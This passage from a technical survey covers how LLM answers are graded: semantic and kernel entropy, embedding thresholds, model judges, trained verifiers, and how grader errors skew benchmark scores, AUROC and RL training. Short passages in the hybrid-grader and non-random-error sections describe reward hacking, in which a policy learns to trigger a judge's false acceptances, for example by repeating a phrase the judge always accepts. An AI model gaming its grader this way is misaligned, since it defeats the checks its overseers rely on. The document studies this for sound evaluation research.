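Hard groups discard information about how different the answers are. A model that answers "apple" half the time and "Granny Smith" the other half gets the same semantic entropy as one that alternates between "apple" and "house". Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, keep the degrees of similarity instead. Their method starts with the probabilities that an NLI classifier gives its labels and combines the results in both directions into a weight $W_{ij}$ for each pair of answers. It then computes

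$$L=D-W,\qquad K=e^{-tL}$$

where D is a diagonal matrix holding the sum of each row of W. The matrix L is the *graph Laplacian*, and K is the *heat kernel*. It describes how heat placed on one answer would spread to the others along the links in time t, so closely linked answers end up sharing most of their heat. The program rescales K so that its diagonal adds up to 1, finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and computes their entropy, $-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i$. Physicists use the same formula, the von Neumann entropy, for mixtures of quantum states.

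For two answers joined by a weight w, the rescaled eigenvalues are $1/(1+e^{-2wt})$ and $e^{-2wt}/(1+e^{-2wt})$. With t = 1, the score is 0.69 if the answers are unrelated (w = 0), 0.58 if w = 0.5, and 0.37 if w = 1. Hard grouping would give either 0.69 or 0. The score for a perfect match depends on t, and would be almost 0 at t = 5. Nikitin and colleagues suggest choosing t by its performance on a validation set, or by plotting how the score falls as links are added and avoiding values of t that make it collapse too soon. They also use the Matérn kernel, which is more flexible and has an extra parameter, and prove that semantic entropy is a special case of their method.

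Graded similarity is an improvement for some questions but not others. If two answers are close because both are roughly right, a lower uncertainty score makes sense. But Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that was asked what the drug sotorasib targets and sometimes gave the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. An operator that rated these answers as nearly the same would lower the uncertainty score and hide a medical error.

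Other *spectral* scores also use eigenvalues. If every weight in W is 0 or 1 and the answers fall into k separate groups, exactly k eigenvalues of the Laplacian are zero. With graded weights, the number of eigenvalues near zero approximates the number of meanings. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes several scores based on the Laplacian. It also describes one that takes vectors from inside the model that produced the answers and uses the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix to measure how far the answers diverge. This score requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give for commercial models.

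### Embeddings and their thresholds

An encoder converts a text into a list of numbers, called its *embedding*. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The program needs a threshold to turn this number into a yes-or-no verdict. Hoche and colleagues put two answers in the same group if their cosine is above 0.5 (an angle below 60 degrees).

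Like a numeric tolerance, this threshold isn't transitive. If three embeddings lie in a plane at 0, 50 and 100 degrees, the middle one matches both of the others, but those two don't match each other. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so swapping the two answers never changes the verdict, whereas it can when entailment is checked in only one direction.

The right threshold depends on the encoder. General-purpose encoders mostly measure whether two texts are about the same topic, and "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" plainly are. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in correct answers, a general-purpose encoder gave the original and changed versions an average cosine of 0.91, so a threshold of 0.5 would be useless for it. They trained an encoder of their own. It reads the question together with each answer, and its training data consists of triplets: two correct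 answers to a question and one incorrect answer to the same question. If a and b are the embeddings of the correct answers and n is that of the incorrect one, the loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; a\cdot n-a\cdot b+0.2\bigr)$$

The loss reaches zero once the correct pair's similarity exceeds the mismatched pair's by at least 0.2. A model judge labeled which answers were correct, so nobody had to label which were equivalent. The judge's mistakes can pass into the operator, however. If the judge rejected "Eric Arthur Blair", training would push Blair's embedding away from Orwell's. The method also assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, although "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" can both be correct.

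*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) looks for compact groups of answers instead of setting a threshold for pairs. It uses K-medoids, which picks K of the sampled answers as representatives and assigns every other answer to the nearest one. The program tries several values of K and discards any grouping in which some group's average distance to its representative exceeds a limit. It then chooses among the remaining values of K using an index that compares the spread within groups to the distance between them. The result is easy to inspect because each representative is an actual answer.

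The distance limit is still a threshold, and Raveendran and colleagues tuned it between 0.10 and 0.50 for each combination of model and dataset. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos, so these values correspond to cosines of 0.995 and 0.875. They chose the setting with the highest AUROC, which requires knowing which answers are correct, while the original entailment method needs no such labels. The procedure also considers only two or more clusters (K ≥ 2) unless all the embeddings are practically identical, so ten different wordings of "Paris" would usually be split into at least two groups, making the model seem less certain than it was.

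### Model judges

A model judge needs no distance measure because its prompt describes the task in words. For grading, Farquhar and colleagues gave the judge the question, the expected answer and the proposed answer, and told it to reply "yes" or "no" to whether the two answers mean the same within the context of the question. If a dataset had several reference answers, they listed them all in the prompt and asked whether the proposed answer matched any of them.

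With a reference-free prompt, the model instead judges whether the proposed answer is true. Farquhar and colleagues used one as a baseline, first showing the model a list of "brainstormed" answers that it had generated earlier. To grade an answer about who wrote *1984*, a reference-free judge has to know the author, while a reference-based judge only has to tell whether two names belong to the same person. The reference-free judge is therefore likely to accept errors that it would make itself, but a mistaken reference answer can't mislead it.

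The wording of the prompt settles some of the hard cases from the first section, such as whether to accept extra detail, but finding one wording that suits every benchmark is difficult. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, ran a large language model with several prompts on the same responses and found that many verdicts disagreed. They had to write separate prompts for some datasets, including one in Chinese for the Chinese version of SimpleQA. A judge also has to take the task into account. If the task is to simplify an expression, a response that repeats the original expression is mathematically equivalent to the reference answer but should fail.

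A developer can use the probability the judge gives to "yes" instead of a yes-or-no verdict. If that probability isn't available, the developer can estimate it by running the prompt repeatedly and taking the share of "yes" replies. Farquhar and colleagues did this with ten runs for their reference-free baseline. Ten runs can produce only eleven different values, and the standard error is about 0.16 when the true probability is one half.

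A probability has to pass some cut-off before it becomes a verdict. Suppose a judge gives three correct answers probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40, and three wrong ones 0.60, 0.20 and 0.05:

| Cut-off | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.7 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.9 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Raising the cut-off can only increase false rejections and reduce false acceptances. A judge that outputs the likelier of the two words has a cut-off of 0.5, which gives more total errors than any other cut-off in this example except 0.9. Finding a better cut-off requires labelled examples, and the best value for one benchmark may not suit another.

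Many judge models don't output such a probability, because their developers trained them to rate qualities such as helpfulness on a scale. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) warns against using a cut-off to turn these ratings into verdicts, since the models never learned to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Trained verifiers

Chen and colleagues instead trained models, called xVerify, specifically for this decision. xVerify receives the question, the whole response and the reference answer, and classifies the response as correct or incorrect. Using the whole response removes the separate extraction step, so an answer without a box around it no longer fails automatically.

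They built the training data from the responses of 15 language models to 17 benchmarks. GPT-4o labeled each response twice, with two different prompts, and people checked the harder mathematics problems and the cases where the two labels disagreed. People checked all of the test data. The researchers then added variations by renumbering multiple-choice options, rewriting mathematical answers in three to five equivalent forms, and rephrasing the sentence that states the final answer, for example from "The answer is B" to "The most appropriate answer is B". They used the final training set of 43,204 examples to train 14 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

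Liu and colleagues designed CompassVerifier for both benchmarks and training. It has a third label, "invalid", for responses that break off, repeat themselves endlessly or refuse to answer. Developers can use this label to count refusals separately from wrong answers, but not from cut-off or repetitive responses.

Liu and colleagues started with more than 1.3 million responses and removed those on which three Qwen2.5 models gave the same verdict, treating them as too easy. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, then judged the remaining responses with several prompts. The responses on which its verdicts agreed became training data, and people labeled the rest, most of which went into the test set. This process saves a great deal of human work, but if all three Qwen models made the same mistake on a response, it was removed as easy and the verifier couldn't learn from it.

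Experts checked 5,000 labels and explained why the wrong ones were wrong. Liu and colleagues sorted these explanations into more than 20 types of error and generated further training examples of each. They also had DeepSeek-V3 write up to three equivalent versions of mathematical answers. A symbolic algebra program then checked these versions, so the model is trained partly with the rules from the previous section, which it is meant to replace.

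### Calling a model only when a rule rejects

A hybrid grader uses a model to recheck the answers that a rule rejects. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with a rule-based checker that rarely accepts wrong answers but rejects many correct ones. If the checker accepts an answer, that decision is final. If it rejects one, a small model reads the question, the reference answer and the extracted answer, and outputs "True" or "False". The small model is a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, fine-tuned on 159,000 examples, half of them with correct answers. Larger language models labelled the examples. Some were real answers that the rule had rejected, and others were artificial variations in notation or rounding.

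Since an answer passes if either part accepts it, adding the model can only lower the rate of false rejections and raise the rate of false acceptances. Suppose the rule rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones. If the model accepts nine out of ten of the correct answers that the rule rejected, false rejections fall from 14% to 1.4%. If it also accepts 5% of the wrong answers that the rule rejected, false acceptances rise from 1% to about 6%. The hybrid is also more vulnerable than the rule alone to reward hacking, the concern that led DeepSeek to prefer rules, because a policy can now earn a reward by exploiting the small model's errors.

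### What the comparisons cost

N answers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and testing entailment takes two classifier passes per pair. Grouping usually takes fewer comparisons, because each new answer is compared with only one member of each group. If all the answers match, it takes N − 1 comparisons. An encoder processes each answer once, and comparing the resulting vectors takes almost no time.

| Method | Operator | Aggregator | Model passes for 20 answers |
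|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | entailment in both directions | groups, then entropy | 38 to 380 |
| Kernel language entropy | entailment probabilities | entropy of eigenvalues | 380 |
| Liu's spectral method | prompted language model | spectral clustering, then entropy | 380 |
| Embedding semantic entropy | distance between embeddings | K-medoids, then entropy | 20 |

With 20 answers per question, Hoche and colleagues measured 1.1 to 1.2 seconds per question for the entailment comparisons and 0.03 to 0.04 seconds for their encoder. These times exclude sampling the answers, which often takes longer. *Semantic Uncertainty* notes that comparing a pair with DeBERTa takes less time than generating a single token with the much larger model under study. The time saved by embeddings therefore matters most when the answers are short or the model that produces them is small.

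Grading takes one judge call per answer, but training requires grading a very large number of answers. Xu and colleagues used batches of 128 questions with eight responses each, or 1,024 verdicts per training step. Their hybrid called the small model only for rejected answers, so it added just 6% overhead to training. They also tried a version that wrote an analysis before its verdict, but found it too slow for training.

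## What theory says about errors in a grader

Every grader described so far makes some errors. The simplest assumption is that they are random: the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on its wording or the question. If an answer is correct with probability p, the grader then accepts it with probability

$$a=p\,(1-\rho^-)+(1-p)\,\rho^+=\rho^++Jp,\qquad J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

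On a graph of a against p, this is a straight line from ρ+, where the model is always wrong, to 1 − ρ−, where it is always right. Its slope, J, is called Youden's index. J is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones.

### Benchmark scores

On a benchmark, p is the model's true accuracy and a is the score it gets on average. If a grader rejects 14% of correct answers, the average Huang and colleagues found for three rule-based checkers, and accepts 1% of wrong ones, then J is 0.85. A model with a true accuracy of 70% would score 0.01 + 0.85 × 0.70, or 60.5%.

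Scores are too high when the true accuracy is below ρ+/(ρ+ + ρ−) and too low when it is above. This crossover is 6.7% for this grader, so it underrates almost every model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, which puts the crossover at 75%. With that judge, a model that is right 20% of the time would score 42%, and one that is right 95% of the time would score 87%.

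If a grader's error rates are the same for two models, random errors don't change the models' order, but they shrink the gap between their scores to J times its true size, where J is the share of correct answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Error rates often differ between models, however. The Open LLM Leaderboard's old checker, for example, couldn't read DeepSeek's boxed answers. Suppose a grader accepts 1% of wrong answers from both models but rejects 14% of one model's correct answers and only 5% of the other's. If the first model's true accuracy is 70% and the second's is 65%, the first scores 60.5% and the second scores 62.1%, which reverses their order.

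The bias is easy to remove if the error rates are known. Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. To apply it to model judges, Lee and colleagues have people label a separate calibration set of m₁ correct and m₀ wrong answers, and measure the judge's sensitivity (1 − ρ−) and specificity (1 − ρ+) on it. If the judge then grades n test answers and accepts a share a of them, the corrected accuracy and its standard error are

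$$\hat p=\frac{a-\rho^+}{J},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac1J\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}+(1-\hat p)^2\,\frac{\rho^+(1-\rho^+)}{m_0}+\hat p^2\,\frac{\rho^-(1-\rho^-)}{m_1}}$$

The 95% confidence interval is roughly p̂ ± 1.96 SE. Lee and colleagues refine this by adding one accepted and one rejected answer to each half of the calibration set and 1.92 of each to the test results. They then recompute everything, cut off the interval at 0 and 1, and shift its center by

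$$2\times1.96^2\left(\hat p\,\frac{\rho^-(1-\rho^-)}{m_1}-(1-\hat p)\,\frac{\rho^+(1-\rho^+)}{m_0}\right)$$

Suppose the grader accepts 605 of 1,000 test answers. On a calibration set of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, it rejects 14 correct answers and accepts one wrong answer. The corrected accuracy is 70%, with an interval from 63.9% to 77.7%. Without the correction, the usual interval around 60.5% is from 57.5% to 63.5%, which is much narrower and doesn't contain the true accuracy.

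About 70% of the variance in this example comes from having only 100 correct answers in the calibration set. Even an unlimited number of test questions would narrow the interval only from 14 points to 12. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labeling a small pilot set, such as ten answers of each kind, and using the results to decide how many more of each to label.

The correction still works if the share of correct answers differs between the calibration set and the test set. Lee and colleagues show that some alternatives become biased when the two sets differ, although they can have lower variance. But the correction does require the checker's error rates to be the same on both sets. Rates measured on short whole-number answers would be a poor guide to how often a checker misjudges intervals and matrices.

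### The learning signal

In RLVR, a correct response receives an average reward of ρ+ + J, and a wrong one receives ρ+. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes the shared ρ+ and leaves the difference between correct and wrong responses, scaled by J.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that random errors multiply the average gradient by exactly J in Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In ordinary GRPO, the factor is J times the ratio of two standard deviations, that of the correct rewards to that of the rewards the grader gives. The two kinds of error can then have very different effects even when J is the same:

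| Grader (J = 0.8 in both rows) | Model right 5% of the time | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepts 20% of wrong answers | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| rejects 20% of correct answers | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

On a hard question, false acceptances make rewards vary a lot for reasons unrelated to correctness. This raises their standard deviation, so dividing by it shrinks the useful part of the signal. False rejections have the same effect on an easy question.

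Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model what this signal does over a whole training run. They treat a question as a choice among a few recurring ways of answering, called modes, and replace random sampling with averages, which physicists call a mean-field approximation. With one correct mode and one wrong mode, the probability of a correct answer changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}}\;p^2(1-p)^2$$

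where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction:

- If J is above zero, accuracy rises toward 100%.
- If J is zero, training has no systematic effect.
- If J is below zero, accuracy falls toward zero.

According to this theory, any grader that is better than chance eventually trains the policy as well as a perfect one, but more slowly. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect grader.

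The speed of learning also depends on which kind of error lowers J. Take two graders with J = 0.3, one that rejects 70% of correct answers and one that accepts 70% of wrong ones. If the model is right 13% of the time, the equation gives 2.3 times faster learning with the first grader. This fits Rad and colleagues' coding experiments, in which a model that started at about 13% accuracy learned more with the first kind of grader. Near perfect accuracy, the second grader gives faster learning. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if the grader never rejects correct answers, but only 1/t if it rejects any at random.

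The prediction assumes that training takes small steps and uses responses sampled from the current policy. It also assumes that the policy sometimes answers correctly at the start, because otherwise there are no correct answers to reinforce, and that J keeps the same sign throughout training.

The prediction of equal final accuracy also requires training without a KL penalty, a common term that keeps the policy close to the model it started from. With the penalty, accuracy settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the starting model. Grader errors weaken the reward's pull, so accuracy settles closer to where it started. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that it ends strictly lower than with a perfect grader. In their equations, a policy that starts at 30% accuracy under a deliberately strong penalty (β = 2) settles at 54% with a perfect grader and at 41% with a grader whose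 error rates are both 25%.

Real runs also stop after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning can mean a worse final model. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that the accuracy gap persisted in small Qwen models even with much more compute.

The correction for benchmark scores also works on rewards. Subtracting ρ+ from each reward and dividing by J gives an unbiased estimate of the correct reward. But this has no effect in ordinary GRPO, which cancels it by subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without grading errors.

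### When answering pays more than "I don't know"

Suppose a developer pays a policy 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, and t for "I don't know". Answering earns ρ+ + Jp on average. If J is positive, answering therefore pays more than abstaining when

$$p>\frac{t-\rho^+}{J}$$

With t = 0.5 and a perfect grader, the policy should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold for rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering then earns 2p − 1 on average, which is positive when p is above 0.5. Adding 1 to each of these rewards and halving the result gives 1, 0.5 and 0, which are the rewards used here.

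Errors move the threshold:

| False rejections (ρ−) | False acceptances (ρ+) | Answering pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 38% | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 30% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.50 |

If a grader rejects 38% of correct answers, a policy that is 75% likely to be right earns more reward by saying "I don't know" than by answering. Such a rate is realistic, since El Mansouri and colleagues estimated that AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, rejects 39% of correct answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones. That would put the threshold for answering at 0.82. False acceptances have the opposite effect and encourage guessing.

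When the grader's error rates are high enough, the better choice no longer depends on p. At t = 0.5, if the grader rejects more than half of correct answers, abstaining always has the higher expected reward, even when p = 1. If it accepts more than half of wrong answers and J is still positive, answering always has the higher expected reward. Equal error rates leave the threshold at 0.5, but they shrink the difference in expected reward between answering and abstaining, which weakens the training signal.

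A developer who knows the error rates can restore a desired threshold p* by setting the reward for abstaining to ρ+ + Jp*. With 38% false rejections and a desired threshold of 0.5, that reward is 0.31 instead of 0.5. This analysis assumes that the grader always recognizes an abstention and that the policy can estimate its own chance of being right. A later section covers the empirical question of whether trained models behave this way.

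### Split and merged groups

The rates ρ+ and ρ− don't apply to the grouping behind semantic entropy, where the possible errors are false splits and false merges. Suppose ten samples contain eight answers with one meaning and two with another:

| Grouping | Group sizes | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 8, 2 | 0.50 |
| larger group split | 4, 4, 2 | 1.05 |
| everything merged | 10 | 0 |

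Splitting a group that holds a share s of the samples into equal halves adds s × ln 2 to the entropy, which is 0.55 here. A single split can therefore make a fairly confident model look less certain than a model that is truly divided. Ten samples with three meanings, in groups of five, three and two, have an entropy of 1.03, slightly less than the 1.05 in the table.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) shows that even when answers are grouped correctly, the discrete formula underestimates entropy at typical sample sizes, because a small sample misses some less common meanings. If a model gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, the true entropy is 0.20. But about 60% of the time, ten samples will all be the first answer, and the estimate will be 0.

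To adjust for this, McCabe and colleagues build on ecologists' method for estimating how many species a survey has missed. If $f_1$ of the n samples are alone in their groups, the estimated share of the model's answers whose meaning has already appeared is $1-f_1/n$. False splits could distort this estimate. If a program puts one of the eight matching answers in a group of its own, the groups are seven, two and one. The lone answer then counts as evidence of unseen meanings, so the adjustment raises an entropy that was already too high.

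### AUROC with imperfect labels

Testing an uncertainty score also requires a grader. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out how the grader's errors affect AUROC. Let u be the share of accepted answers that are correct, v the share of rejected answers that are wrong, and A the true AUROC. They first assume that the grader's errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score within the correct answers and within the wrong ones.

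To measure AUROC, a researcher compares accepted answers with rejected ones. A pair has the right labels with probability uv and reversed labels with probability (1 − u)(1 − v). In all other pairs, both answers are correct or both are wrong, so the score does no better than chance. Adding up these cases and simplifying gives

$$\text{measured AUROC}=0.5+(u+v-1)(A-0.5)$$

Errors therefore pull every method's AUROC toward 0.5 by the same factor, and the ranking of methods stays the same as long as u + v is above 1, which is true whenever J is positive. The factor differs from J because u and v also depend on how often the model is right. With 14% false rejections and 1% false acceptances, the factor is 0.75 for a model with 70% accuracy, so an AUROC of 0.79 appears as 0.72 and one of 0.69 as 0.64. The same grader makes uncertainty scores look much worse when the model is stronger. At 95% accuracy,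 most rejected answers are correct, so the factor falls to 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.79 appears as 0.58.

The ranking can change if the errors are related to the score. Santilli and colleagues show that AUROC comes out too high if the grader tends to accept answers with low uncertainty scores and reject those with high ones, regardless of whether they are correct. It comes out too low in the reverse case.

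Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones are long. Length is then useless as an uncertainty score, with a true AUROC of 0.5. But if the grader rejects every wrong answer and every long correct one, all the accepted answers are short and two thirds of the rejected ones are long. Counting ties as half, the measured AUROC is 0.83.

Santilli and colleagues found that length affects both common uncertainty scores and common graders. They suggest that rare words may also affect both, since unfamiliar wording can raise a model's uncertainty and reduce overlap with the reference answer. Using the same language model as the judge and in the uncertainty method could also produce related errors.

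### When errors aren't random

A string matcher that rejects "Eric Arthur Blair" does so every time. The acceptance line still holds for each question if ρ+ and ρ− are the rates for the answers the model currently gives to that question. But rates averaged over a whole dataset can be misleading.

Suppose a checker can't read intervals, and 38% of the questions have intervals as answers. The policy would learn at full speed on the other questions and get no signal on the interval questions. Overall, the checker would reject about 38% of correct answers, and its average J of 0.62 would wrongly predict slower learning on every question. If "I don't know" earned a reward of 0.5, a policy that could recognize interval questions would do best to abstain on all of them, however well it could solve them. Its confidence threshold for answering the other questions would stay at 0.5.

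A wrong reference answer can make J negative for a single question. If the stored answer for the largest ethnic group in Mexico is "K'iche", the grader rejects every correct answer and accepts that wrong one. The theory then predicts that a policy that sometimes answers "K'iche" will learn to do so more often.

Some evidence suggests that errors cluster by question. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied 24,998 groups of eight responses from a small Qwen model to mathematics questions. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so eight verdicts carried about as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was strong for fractions, roots and intervals, and close to zero for answers with units. Xin notes that part of the correlation may reflect question difficulty. For instance, a question that the model never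 answers correctly can't produce false rejections.

The most serious gap in the theory concerns false acceptances that a policy can learn to trigger. Suppose a judge accepts any response containing a certain phrase, and 1% of wrong responses happen to contain it. With no other errors, J is 0.99, which looks nearly perfect. But training rewards the phrase, so it becomes more common and ρ+ rises. Gupta and Joshi report that no equivalent of the mean-field analysis exists yet for such errors.

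Rad and colleagues show that when several modes are correct, GRPO gradually concentrates on the one that was most common at the start. GRPO's updates depend only on the reward, which suggests that the same should hold for any modes the grader always accepts, even incorrect ones. For example, if the policy starts out using a phrase that the grader always accepts 1% of the time, GRPO should concentrate on the correct answer if the policy initially gives it 5% of the time, but on the phrase if it gives the correct answer only 0.5% of the time. However, this analysis treats each question separately, while a real policy can learn a phrase on one question and use it on all the others.

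## Measured error rates: human graders and constructed test answers

The theory takes ρ+ and ρ− as given. Researchers can measure them by having people grade a sample of real responses, or by constructing test answers whose correct verdict is certain, such as a reference answer of "1/2" with a period added. Human grading covers what models actually write, but it is slow and graders sometimes disagree. Constructed answers are cheap and need no human judgment, but models may seldom write anything like them.

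### Graders compared with people

Bulian and colleagues published over 23,000 human judgments of answers that several systems gave to SQuAD questions. A small classifier they trained on these judgments predicted people's verdicts better than token F1 did. A year later, Kamalloo and colleagues found that OpenAI's InstructGPT, answering without examples, scored nearly 60 points higher when people graded its answers than when they were graded by exact matching. The automatic graders available then could replace string matching in some cases, but not for the long answers that language models write.

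Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with newer judges. The share of verdicts on which a grader and a person agree can be misleading, because if a model is right 70% of the time, a grader that accepts everything agrees with people on 70% of its answers. They therefore used Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance:

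$$\pi=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},\qquad P_e=\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2+\left(1-\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of answers on which the two agree, and p and q are the shares of answers that each one marks correct. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The grader that accepts everything gets −0.18.

The first test used answers from Qwen2.5-7B to the hardest problems in MATH. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. Since about half of the answers were correct, these scores correspond to agreement on roughly 99% and 86% of them. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference answer, far better than DeepSeek-V3, which is about 400 times its size, did without it.

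However, this test used Math-Verify as the standard instead of human graders. If a judge correctly accepted an answer that Math-Verify wrongly rejected, the test counted the judge as wrong.

Chandak and colleagues studied grading on questions with answers in words. Four models answered questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, without seeing the multiple-choice options. Two of the researchers independently graded about 800 responses per benchmark against the reference answers, using web searches and calculators. Among the model judges given the reference answers, the best were recent DeepSeek and Llama models, which agreed with a person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. The small Qwen3-4B came close. Judges that weren't given the reference answers did much worse. For DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, over 80% of the errors were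 false acceptances.

These results cover only questions that both researchers considered specific enough to answer without multiple-choice options and that had a single correct answer. This filter left 493 of 800 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 of 198 from GPQA-Diamond, and removed many questions in law, psychology and history.

Agreement can also hide a mistake in the instructions. The human graders and the judges both allowed a relative error of 1% in numerical answers, so both should accept 413 when the reference answer is 412. If the question asked for an exact count, both would be wrong, but their agreement would still raise π.

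### Two benchmarks for graders

Two groups have since published sets of labeled responses for testing graders, and both called theirs *VerifyBench*. For one of them, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected reasoning questions from 41 sources and had 22 models answer them. At least two people graded each of the selected responses, and another person settled disagreements. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong response.

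Because half of the responses are correct, J equals twice the accuracy minus 1. The same researchers built a harder set of 1,000 responses, 709 of them wrong, from cases on which five strong judges had split three to two.

| Grader | Accuracy, main set | J, main set | Accuracy, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, with reference | 95.9% | 0.92 | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reference | 95.8% | 0.92 | 71.8% |
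| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6% | 0.85 | 87.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, with reference | 83.3% | 0.67 | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reference | 78.9% | 0.58 | not reported |
| Math-Verify | 67.0% | 0.34 | 76.0% |
| a grader that rejects everything | 50.0% | 0 | 70.9% |

Most of the judges scored between 5 and 19 points lower without the reference answer. Accuracy also depended on model size. With the reference answer, Qwen3 models got 81% right at 1.7 billion parameters and 92% at 4 billion, while a Llama model with 1 billion did worse than random guessing.

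Math-Verify scored low mainly because of answers it wasn't built to read. It judged 86% of numerical answers correctly but only 52% of answers in words, where it was almost unable to separate correct answers from wrong ones.

The hard set is a poor guide to a grader's general quality. A grader that rejects everything would get 70.9% on it, almost as much as GPT-4o's 72.6%. The five judges used to select the responses are also at a disadvantage, because the set includes only items that at least two of them got wrong. They can't average much more than 60% on this set, even though they average 91% on the main one. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B were among the five, while gpt-oss-120b and CompassVerifier were not.

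Yan and colleagues also found that accuracy varied with the type of answer. GPT-4o judged 98% of sets correctly, but 87% of answers with several values and 78% of equations. Judges often rejected an answer because its values were in a different order from the reference, even when order didn't matter. They also rejected expressions that would have matched the reference after simplification. An answer checker with symbolic algebra can often match such expressions.

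The other benchmark, *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), has 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The responses all came from one model, QwQ-32B, and average more than 4,500 tokens, so a grader has to find the answer within long reasoning. About 45% of the responses are correct. The rules count a response as wrong if it reaches the right result but then states a different final answer.

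In one test, the graders read the whole response and could write at most eight tokens. The largest xVerify model had an accuracy of 91% and accepted 85% of correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model used as a judge, had an accuracy of 84% and accepted 94% of correct answers. Given these figures and the share of responses that were correct, the xVerify model must have accepted about 4% of wrong answers and Qwen2.5-7B about 25%. The xVerify model has the higher J overall (0.81 against 0.69), but it accepted only 54% of correct answers in mathematics.

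Under the eight-token limit, Qwen3 and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models produced no valid verdicts because they reason before they answer. A developer who counted missing verdicts as "incorrect" would have recorded a false-rejection rate of 100%, although the models might have judged well with a higher limit.

Disagreement between human annotators limits how precisely any of these studies can measure a good grader. Li and colleagues report agreement scores of 0.88 to 0.92 between annotators. If these are plain percentages, two annotators disagreed on about one response in ten. If they are corrected for chance, as π is, two annotators disagreed on about one in twenty. Either way, a grader that differs from the labels on 4% of responses may be right in some of those cases. Annotators can agree on a final label for each response by discussing it, but that label may still be wrong.

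### Errors that depend on who wrote the answer

Studies of medical questions give further evidence that a grader's error rates can differ from one model to the next. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper on language in health care, compared model judges with experts on open-ended medical questions in French. The judges included GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Qwen model and MedGemma-27B, which Google adapted to medicine.

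The judges' agreement with the experts varied substantially depending on which model had written the answers. According to *Who Judges the Judge?*, MedGemma and the Qwen model agreed best with the experts, ahead of the two commercial models. Fine-tuning a small judge on a limited amount of data improved its agreement and made it less sensitive to which model had written the answers.

One possible reason is that models differ in how closely they follow the wording of a typical reference answer. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts each graded 200 answers, with the reference answer as context. The experts focused on clinically or linguistically important errors, while the model judges relied more on surface overlap with the reference and often missed contextual mistakes. Such a judge would favor a model that writes in the style of the exam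 key.

The experts also rejected 167 of the 1,200 items (14%) because the question was invalid. That share is higher than the error rate of most of the judges in the table above. The researchers had rewritten multiple-choice exam questions as open-ended ones, and a rewritten question can have correct answers that the original key doesn't list.

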